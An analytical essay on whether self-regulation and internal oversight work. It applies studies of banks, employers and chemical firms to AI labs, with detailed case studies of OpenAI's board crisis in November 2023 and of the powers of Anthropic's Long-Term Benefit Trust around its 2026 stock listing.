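In the employment data, a rule also had less effect by itself than when someone checked compliance. Companies that sell to the federal government must take affirmative action, but Kalev and colleagues found that becoming a federal contractor did not by itself raise the proportion of managers who were white women, Black women or Black men. A compliance review by federal officials raised the odds for white women and for Black men by about 8% each. A discrimination lawsuit raised them by about 15% for white women, 5% for Black women and 3% for Black men. About a third of the contractors had ever faced a review.

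In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study which facilities complied better after committing to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

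The facilities that made promises and those that regulators watched were not randomly selected, so other differences between facilities may explain part of this. But the result about past conduct fits what Westphal and Zajac found in large corporations, where a company that had left one program unused was more likely to neglect the next.

Lawsuits worked on employers while threats undermined promises about pollution, but the two studies measured different things. A lawsuit can force a company to change how it treats people. A company that makes a promise to escape a penalty may already have what it wanted once the promise is made. If this carries over to AI, a safety committee that a lab announces a week after a scandal deserves more doubt than one it sets up in a quiet month, unless someone outside the lab will check on it.

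Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement backed by penalties. Evidence from the chemical industry supports this. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical producers' association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes. The American chemical manufacturers' association adopted the program in 1988 and required its members to follow the codes. In its early years, the program had no real penalties for members who ignored them. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that companies reported to the government between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. They found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the program.

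The result doesn't prove that joining made any company pollute more, because companies with the worst reputations had the most to gain from membership and companies reported their own emissions. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared code and peer pressure are enough to change behaviour. AI labs' safety frameworks are also codes that companies wrote for themselves, although each lab has its own and some laws now refer to them.

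Self-regulation works better when restraint is profitable. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes lobster fishermen in South Australia who cut their catch limits and earned more, because the lobsters they left in the sea produced more eggs. It contrasts them with industries whose schemes look like public relations. Some AI safety work is also profitable, since customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files. But when a lab holds back a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, the lab bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to other people.

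### How far this carries over to AI labs

Most of these results are averages over many companies, and the effects are small. Finding a 5% to 13% reduction in tail risk took about fifteen years of data on 72 banks. Nobody could detect an effect of that size by watching three or four labs. An outsider can use these studies to form initial expectations of a lab based on its structure, but not to determine whether a particular committee works. A single good piece of evidence about that committee, such as a launch it stopped, should count for more.

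The harms are also much harder to observe. Bank share prices change every trading day, yet even they showed almost no benefit from good risk management in normal times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores on their index earned better stock returns only in the two crisis years. In the larger sample of Aebi and colleagues, the banks with the best returns before the crisis tended to do worse in it. Someone judging banks by their 2006 results would have preferred some of the most reckless ones. Outsiders judging AI labs are in a similar position, because the catastrophes that the labs' safety frameworks are meant to prevent haven't happened. A lab's record of releasing models quickly without visible trouble therefore doesn't show that its oversight works.

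When a bank makes a disastrous bet, its shareholders lose money, which gives the board a reason to listen to the risk officer. A disaster caused by an AI model would mostly harm people who own no part of the lab. A reporting line to the board should therefore help less at a lab than at a bank, unless some directors have a duty or a wish to protect the public.

AI labs also change faster than the workplaces Kalev and colleagues studied. Their data covered a median of 25 years per workplace, and they averaged each program's effect over the whole time it was in place. A lab may release several models and reorganize its safety staff twice before a new committee has learned its job. A committee can use formal powers, such as a veto or a right to address the board, from its first day. Staff, expertise and trusted contacts take longer to build, and frequent reorganizations damage them most.

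Another important limitation for labs is that the studies mostly covered companies that were adding oversight. The banks' scores rose over the period, and the employers rarely dropped a diversity program once they had it. We therefore know much less about what happens when a company removes a responsible person than when it appoints one. The loss could be smaller than the original gain if staff keep the habits that person taught them, or larger if they take the removal as a sign of what management now cares about.

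The most serious difficulty is that companies choose their own structures. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the years that followed, and they did not strengthen it any faster. Lasting differences in attitude seem to explain a good part of why some banks had stronger oversight than others.

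This matters more to a regulator who wants to make every lab appoint a high-ranking safety officer than to an outsider who only wants to know which labs are careful. A careless lab might comply with the regulator's rule and carry on as before. The outsider can still treat a powerful safety officer as a sign of caution, even if the officer didn't cause it. But in that case the officer's rank is better evidence of the lab's general attitude than of the effect of its latest reorganization.

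Such signs also become less informative once investors, regulators and journalists start to look for them, because companies that don't care about a feature's purpose will then adopt it too, as probably happened with the chief risk officer. The features that are hardest to copy should stay informative the longest. A lab can quickly create the post of chief safety officer, but it has to give something up to pay that person as much as its top executives or to let outside inspectors see its test results regularly.

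## The power to appoint and dismiss: OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal power over the company than most overseers have. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors or staff, and they did so on November 17. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The crisis showed that a board can have legal power, meaning its decisions are valid in law, without having effective power, which also requires those decisions to hold when the people they affect resist.

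Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the company's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Former directors testified at the trial in spring 2026, and the exhibits included private messages from the days of the crisis. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The messages deserve more weight than the testimony, because the witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier and some had a lot at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that his share of the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

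### What the board could legally do

In 2023 OpenAI's investors and staff held their stakes in for-profit companies that were all controlled by the nonprofit's board, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024). Investors had agreed to cap their returns and to let the charity's purposes govern the business. One company's operating agreement advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". A majority of the directors could add or remove directors, so the board chose its own members. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article published during the crisis, described the board as answerable only to itself.

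The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chair, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders without equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research center at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders could dismiss Altman only with the vote of someone who worked for him.

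Microsoft, the largest investor, had pledged up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It could veto "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. The veto didn't stop the board from removing Altman, and the directors did not consult Microsoft.

### From dismissal to reversal

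The directors had long worried about how little Altman told them. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

By November 2023 Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the outside directors' request he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

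On November 16 Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that evening and told Altman at noon the next day. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave only one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and included no example.

Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, quit within hours, and so did the head of research. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. By Sunday Murati wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft announced the same night that it was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

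By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and he apologized publicly for his part in the dismissal.

Sutskever's change of mind did not affect the board's legal position, because without Altman and Brockman the board had four members and the three outsiders were still a majority. They sought another solution and met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. But a merger was one of the decisions Microsoft could block. On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to Altman's return and a new board.

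### Why a valid dismissal did not hold

OpenAI's staff could leave together. An employee who resigns alone in protest gives up a job and changes little. Once most colleagues have signed a letter, signing is much less risky, and refusing may mean staying at a company that most of the staff are about to leave. Few of an AI lab's assets keep their value without the people who know how to use them, so the directors could not simply hire replacements.

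Most employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. They held equity in a business that investors valued at $80 billion to $90 billion, and a pending sale would have let them turn some of it into cash. That sale would fall through if the company collapsed. Aprill and colleagues remark that the staff's protest might have meant more if the signatories had not had this interest. But money doesn't explain every signature. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. At the trial he said he had supported Altman's return because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

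Microsoft's offer removed much of the risk of leaving, and the board had no comparable offer for those who stayed. Employees wrote in the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced in full, that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Microsoft put the cost of hiring them at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the equity they had not yet received. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a license to its technology, so they could have continued similar work there.

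Finally, the four directors publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no specific examples during the crisis, so employees had only a general accusation to weigh against a leader they knew. Staff wrote in their letter that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and received no written evidence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or an ethical violation, and never got a clear explanation, according to The American Bazaar. *The CEO Is Out In*, a newsletter article from the time, noted that even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless he saw evidence of wrongdoing. The evidence existed, but a lot of it had come from Murati, and Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about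 the dismissal.

### Was the power hollow, misused or too expensive to use?

Some observers conclude that the board never had real power and that Altman and Microsoft were in charge. There is some evidence for this. The board learned of the company's most important product from social media, which suggests it was not supervising much. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Nadella testified that he had been talking about the technology.

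But a company in complete control would have had more than 15 minutes' notice of the dismissal and would not have needed a $25 billion emergency plan. The directors removed Altman and kept him out for several days, against the wishes of almost everyone with a financial stake in OpenAI. The board used its power as written, so this was not what the sociologists call policy–practice decoupling. It was closer to means–ends decoupling, because using the power didn't achieve what the directors wanted.

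More documentary evidence supports the view that the directors had real power and used it badly. After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

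OpenAI never published the full report, and the two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, were people Altman had proposed for the board. They had reason to prefer a finding that let everyone move on. However, Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, later described the process the same way under oath. He said the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and he admitted he had not checked parts of his memo. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought of the DSB, OpenAI's internal safety review board. The dispute concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through DSB review.

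WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety had not motivated the dismissal. The trial testimony makes this finding less reassuring. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the directors' complaints about candor included what Altman had told people about safety processes. McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Part-time directors learn about safety tests mainly from management, so they can't oversee safety if they can't rely on the chief executive's word, whether or not any particular product is dangerous.

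The directors also had a reason for secrecy, since an open inquiry would have given Altman weeks to rally staff and investors, which he later did in a weekend. But the secrecy left nobody outside a small circle prepared to defend the decision. Murati told the directors that she would serve as interim chief executive only if they could "legitimize" it. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought that Murati's own support would have provided the legitimacy she was asking for.

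A more pessimistic view is that even a well-prepared board would have failed because the consequences of dismissing Altman were too severe. About 97% of the staff had threatened to leave, and investors were exploring legal action. Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Toner reportedly told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever remembered her saying something similar. The remark outraged the staff, but it makes sense for a charity that exists to benefit humanity rather than to preserve itself. However, closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work. Several hundred of its researchers might have resumed it at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had authority over it, so the directors risked losing their influence over the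 technology along with the company.

Nobody knows whether the staff would have left. Nadella said hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", and signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. On Monday the three outside directors were ready to test the threat, but they gave in a day later.

The evidence best supports the view that the board used its power poorly and that using it was also likely to do serious damage. On November 16 the board had the chief technology officer and the chief scientist on its side, but within four days both had signed the letter against it. If the directors had first secured a public commitment from Murati and prepared a statement with specific examples, they would probably have kept more of the staff. Better reasons might also have made Microsoft more hesitant, since Nadella was asking for them. It is much less clear that these steps would have been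 enough, because Microsoft would still have wanted to keep the researchers away from its competitors.

### Who chose the next board

Altman negotiated the membership of the new board before he was reinstated. On November 21 he discussed candidates by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* includes an unredacted version of the exchange. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept that board.

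Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his opinions, and at first it appointed none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft had suggested. But one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, joined in March 2024, and Greene and Gordon never joined. The old directors also won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted the review.

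The table compares the boards. It counts as outsiders all directors who did not work for OpenAI at the time.

| Date | Directors | Outsiders | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 of 6 | 4 |
| End of November 2023 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman | 6 of 7 | 1 |
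| May 2026 | Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Altman | 7 of 8 | 1 |

Altman had proposed the first three members of the board that was supposed to oversee him as chief executive, and those three then helped choose the rest. Counting only the outside directors would make oversight of him look much stronger, but their number is a poor guide here, as it was for banks in the financial crisis.

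Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, he answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. OpenAI later partly filled this gap by appointing Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee.

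Outsiders can rarely see how two governance structures would decide the same case, but here they nearly can. The old board dismissed Altman over his conduct, while the new board received WilmerHale's findings about the same conduct and unanimously declared him the right leader. The change of directors therefore looks substantive, and it made the board less likely to dismiss Altman. The comparison is imperfect because the new directors knew more, including what would follow if they dismissed him. D'Angelo was also on both boards and supported both decisions, so the change in membership can't explain the whole difference.

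When OpenAI announced new directors in March 2024, it also announced "important improvements" to its governance, including a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline may be a real gain, because the old board had depended on an executive privately passing on screenshots. The board may have become better informed about management but less willing to remove it. Fried and Reiter (2026) go further in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, arguing that the old directors achieved the opposite of what they intended. The nonprofit kept its legal right to appoint and dismiss directors through all these changes, including the restructuring of October 2025.

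### What an observer could have checked beforehand

Most of the private messages became public only in 2026, but an outsider could have found several warning signs in mid-2023. OpenAI's staff held equity in the for-profit business and the outside directors held none, so a decision that put the mission ahead of the company's value would set the two groups against each other. Microsoft wanted the same scarce researchers and could afford to hire them. An outsider could also have asked where the staff would go if they disagreed with the board, and who would then run the models.

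The answers would be more encouraging at a lab where the overseers had a successor ready who had agreed to defend their decision, and where senior researchers had committed in advance to staying through a change of leadership. Protecting the value of staff equity during a safety dispute would weaken the financial motive to revolt, though it's hard to see how a lab could guarantee its share price.

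Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, had exclusive rights to provide its cloud computing and could use its technology under license. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not train the next model without Microsoft, which wanted him back. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* observes that the board exercised its control over the company but did not anticipate the "effective power" of employees who could leave for Microsoft. Overseers have more time to explain their decisions when a lab has several suppliers, cash in reserve and contracts that don't depend on who is in charge. Time mattered a good deal in November 2023, since the directors gave in before employees had to act on their threat to leave.

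An observer should also ask who would choose the overseers' successors if they had to resign as part of a settlement. OpenAI's bylaws gave that choice to the directors themselves. Nobody outside the board could therefore reject the bargain once three tired directors had accepted it, even though the rule appears to protect the board strongly against investors. State regulators had some authority over the charity's assets, but Aprill and colleagues doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could use it effectively. The board was also small, and the majority that voted for the dismissal included an employee who worked every day with the people the decision angered. A larger board with more outsiders, or one whose new directors needed a separate body's approval, would have been harder to replace in a weekend.

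## The power to undo the arrangement: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so three of them could negotiate away control of the board in a weekend. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors, so a similar deal would need the trustees' agreement. But the Trust's power depends on the rules for removing it. Anthropic's stockholders have always been able to override the trustees if enough stockholders agreed, and the company's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its founders a much larger say in any such decision.

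### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished one in 2023. The trust owns Class T stock, which now carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased the power in because the structure was untested and because it thought young companies work best with few people to consult.

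Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Serving trustees choose later ones and must consider the views of the directors and the chief executive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the rule at the time of the listing as a majority vote of the trustees, with advance notice to a board committee. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

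In law this is a "purpose trust". An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as the children of someone who has died, and they can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, in this case the same one as Anthropic's charter, so its founding document has to name someone else who can enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They would have a strong reason to act if the trustees were too hard on the business, but much less reason if the trustees were too soft. The public has no standing to sue in either case.

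The trustees can ask the company for information and resources. The company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trustees before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis of the company's charter by a writer who uses the name loops, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares.

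The trustees can't use these rights to halt a launch themselves. Under Anthropic's listing documents, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article from the Wall Street Journal, nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Except in the narrow case where the safety policy requires the trust's approval, the trustees have to work through the directors. Suppose Anthropic planned to give a copy of its most capable model to a partner with poor security. The trustees would receive notice and could urge the directors they had elected to vote against the plan. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would still have to win a vote. That might work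 for a deal that takes months to negotiate, but it is unlikely to stop a launch that is only days away.

### Who has filled the seats

Anthropic planned for the first trust-elected director to take a seat in 2023, but Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, did not join until 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, in early 2026. By then the board had seven seats, and in February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of them. It filled the fourth on April 14 with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

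Directors chosen by the trust were a majority for the first time, a year before Anthropic's deadline, but the majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, as loops suggests, and the seat was still empty in early October. The trust's directors then held three of the six occupied seats. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. So for at least four months before the listing, the trust had the right to a majority but didn't have one.

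The table shows who elected the directors in early October and who elects them now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

| Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them | Who fills the seats after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common stock | General stockholder vote, in which the founders have a majority |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors holding preferred stock | The same general vote |
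| Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust, with a further approval needed for one seat |

The trustees have changed even more than the directors. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from that group. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. The fifth position is empty.

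The trustees are distinguished, but none of them comes from AI safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI labs, commented in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It may still be useful, since a former central banker knows something about making unpopular decisions on uncertain evidence. But the trustees would have to rely on others to tell them whether a safeguard had failed, most of whom work for Anthropic.

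### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders own roughly equal stakes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that these stakes were so modest that the founders would have had limited say once the public owned shares. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve more voting power for the founders. This resulted in a single share of new Class F stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, set out the terms on October 26. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, kept the same division of votes. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it had completed the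 sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

The Class F share, held by a company the co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9%. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can direct it, as Wise (2026) observed in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, would need two others. If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

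| Holder | Share of the general vote | Other voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% | None |
| Public, employees and founders with ordinary shares (Class A) | 49.9% | None |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | None | Only where the law requires a vote |
| The trust (Class T) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | None | Votes on a few specified matters |

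The trust's right to elect a majority of the board looks the same before and after the listing, but control of the other three seats has changed. In 2023 Anthropic created one of those seats to give its investors direct representation. The founders' votes now decide that seat too. Investors have therefore lost their guaranteed representative, and the founders, as a single organized group, decide all three seats that the trust doesn't.

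### Who could override the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until February 2026, when the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the directors. A supermajority of stockholders can also act without the trustees, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power, reportedly reaching 85%.

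Overriding the trust takes 85% of the votes, so anyone who can gather slightly more than 15% can protect it. We can roughly estimate from Lichtenberg's figures who could have done so before the listing. Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each founder owned about 240 million, so together they had around 1.7 billion, or a tenth of the total. With modest support from employees, they could have blocked an override.

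Amazon's and Google's large stakes in the company worried some observers. According to Zinner, they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock just after the offering, before the sale of some extra shares. If all shares counted toward the threshold, the two companies together could have blocked an override but would have needed another 57% to carry one out. If only voting shares counted, they had no say, and the founders' portion rose to about 15%, because roughly a third of the stock has no vote. Either way, ending the trust would have required agreement among nearly all of the founders, employees and investors, which an investor who merely disliked a safety decision was unlikely to get.

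If the same 85% threshold applied to the general vote after the listing, Class A holders could not reach it without the founders, since they have only 49.9% of the vote between them. The founders start with 50.1% and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They own around 15% of the Class A shares, so they would have to persuade the holders of about 65% of the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which would help a little.

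Mowshowitz concluded instead, from a close reading of the October filing, that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, regardless of how the public votes. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, a class of stock with no economic value and almost no voting rights. In September Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections. Neither description settles whether Mowshowitz is right, but both fit a rule under which the founders can change the trust only if the employees consent.

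If Mowshowitz is right, the listing changed who can undo the trust far more than it changed the trust itself. An override used to need near-unanimity among people with different interests, but would now need only four founders and enough of the staff. One of those founders is the chief executive, whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee. The employees would be the only independent check, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's staff might be harder to win over, since many joined because of its stated concern for safety. But they also own stock, so if the trust had just blocked a valuable product, voting to keep it would go against their financial interest.

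Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Class T has no expiry date, while Class F lapses when the founders' company shrinks to two members. The trust would then elect the majority of the board, with no founders' bloc to counter it. So the trust may not reach its greatest independence until some later decade, and may be least independent now, while the people who created it are in charge. That timing is odd because the trust is meant to deal with a technology that its creators expect to become dangerous soon.

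### Is a removable trust worth having?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety commitments of AI labs, raised the problem of the override in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in May 2024. Anthropic had published the outline of the trust but not the agreement that governs it. Outsiders didn't know how large the supermajority was, which shares counted, or what it meant that stockholders could "enforce" the trust. The published facts were consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it displeased the stockholders. The "maybe" in the title matters because the argument was about missing evidence and did not show that the trust was powerless.

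More than two years later, loops found that the charter contains no way to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. A second contract, the voting agreement, was also unpublished and might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Anyone who read only the public charter would have thought the trust was much harder to remove than it was.

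The designers included an override because they might have made a mistake. Nobody had run an AI company this way, and trustees who appoint their own successors could become incompetent, captured or eccentric, and nobody could stop them. Anthropic wanted the structure to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but also thought a new design was unlikely to be right the first time. The compromise was to require a supermajority that grew over time. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders, which is a reasonable thing for investors to ask for before they put in billions of dollars.

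Fried and Reiter go further and treat the power to remove such a body as what makes it workable. As Fortune (2026) reports, they consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. They draw a comparison with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. Most of those directors choose their own successors, and Unilever had no right to dismiss them. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states pulled pension money out of Unilever. The next year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling there, and the independent board sued Unilever. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is the danger that directors with a mission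 and no financial stake will impose large costs on owners who can't remove them.

The case supports Fried and Reiter in one respect. Unilever could not remove the board, so it sold the part of the business in dispute. Microsoft prepared something similar in 2023, when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff. An owner facing an overseer that nobody can legally remove will look for another way to escape its control, and the overseer may be left with a company that has lost its business or staff. A lawful way to end the arrangement, if it required broad agreement, could make these maneuvers less tempting.

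But the analogy is limited because the overseers have different purposes. Ben & Jerry's directors could cost Unilever money and embarrass it, and if they were wrong, the harm fell mainly on its shareholders. Anthropic said it created the trust for extreme events, in which the company's decisions could harm people who own none of it. Stockholders also have the most to gain from removing the trustees in those events. An override that is easy to use may be sensible in normal times, but it would let stockholders remove the trustees when the trust is most needed.

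So the threshold matters more than whether an override exists. Anthropic's old rule, which required 85% of a varied group of holders, seems fair to both sides. Investors could override a trust that had clearly gone wrong, but no single faction could punish it for one expensive decision. Stein-Perlman was right to ask for the number, and it was better than he had reason to fear. The version that lets founders and employees override the trust by themselves is harder to defend, and Fried and Reiter's argument does little to support it. They wanted investors to be able to protect themselves from the overseers, but outside investors can't do that if the votes belong to the founders, who are among the people being overseen.

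### What the trust has done so far

The trust has used its power most clearly in appointing four directors: the heads of Novartis and Confluent, a founder of Netflix and a former finance chief of Microsoft. But a company preparing to go public might well have recruited the same people without a trust. The appointments would be better evidence of independence if they had included someone investors or management would have resisted, such as a prominent critic of the company's safety record.

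The trustees also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of one of its models. If the report is accurate, they knew about the model before its general release and discussed the launch with management, unlike OpenAI's directors with ChatGPT in 2022. But the trustees were only giving advice, and the report would be much stronger evidence of their influence if management had wanted a wide release and changed its mind. It isn't known whether that happened, and Anthropic's executives may have been planning a limited rollout anyway.

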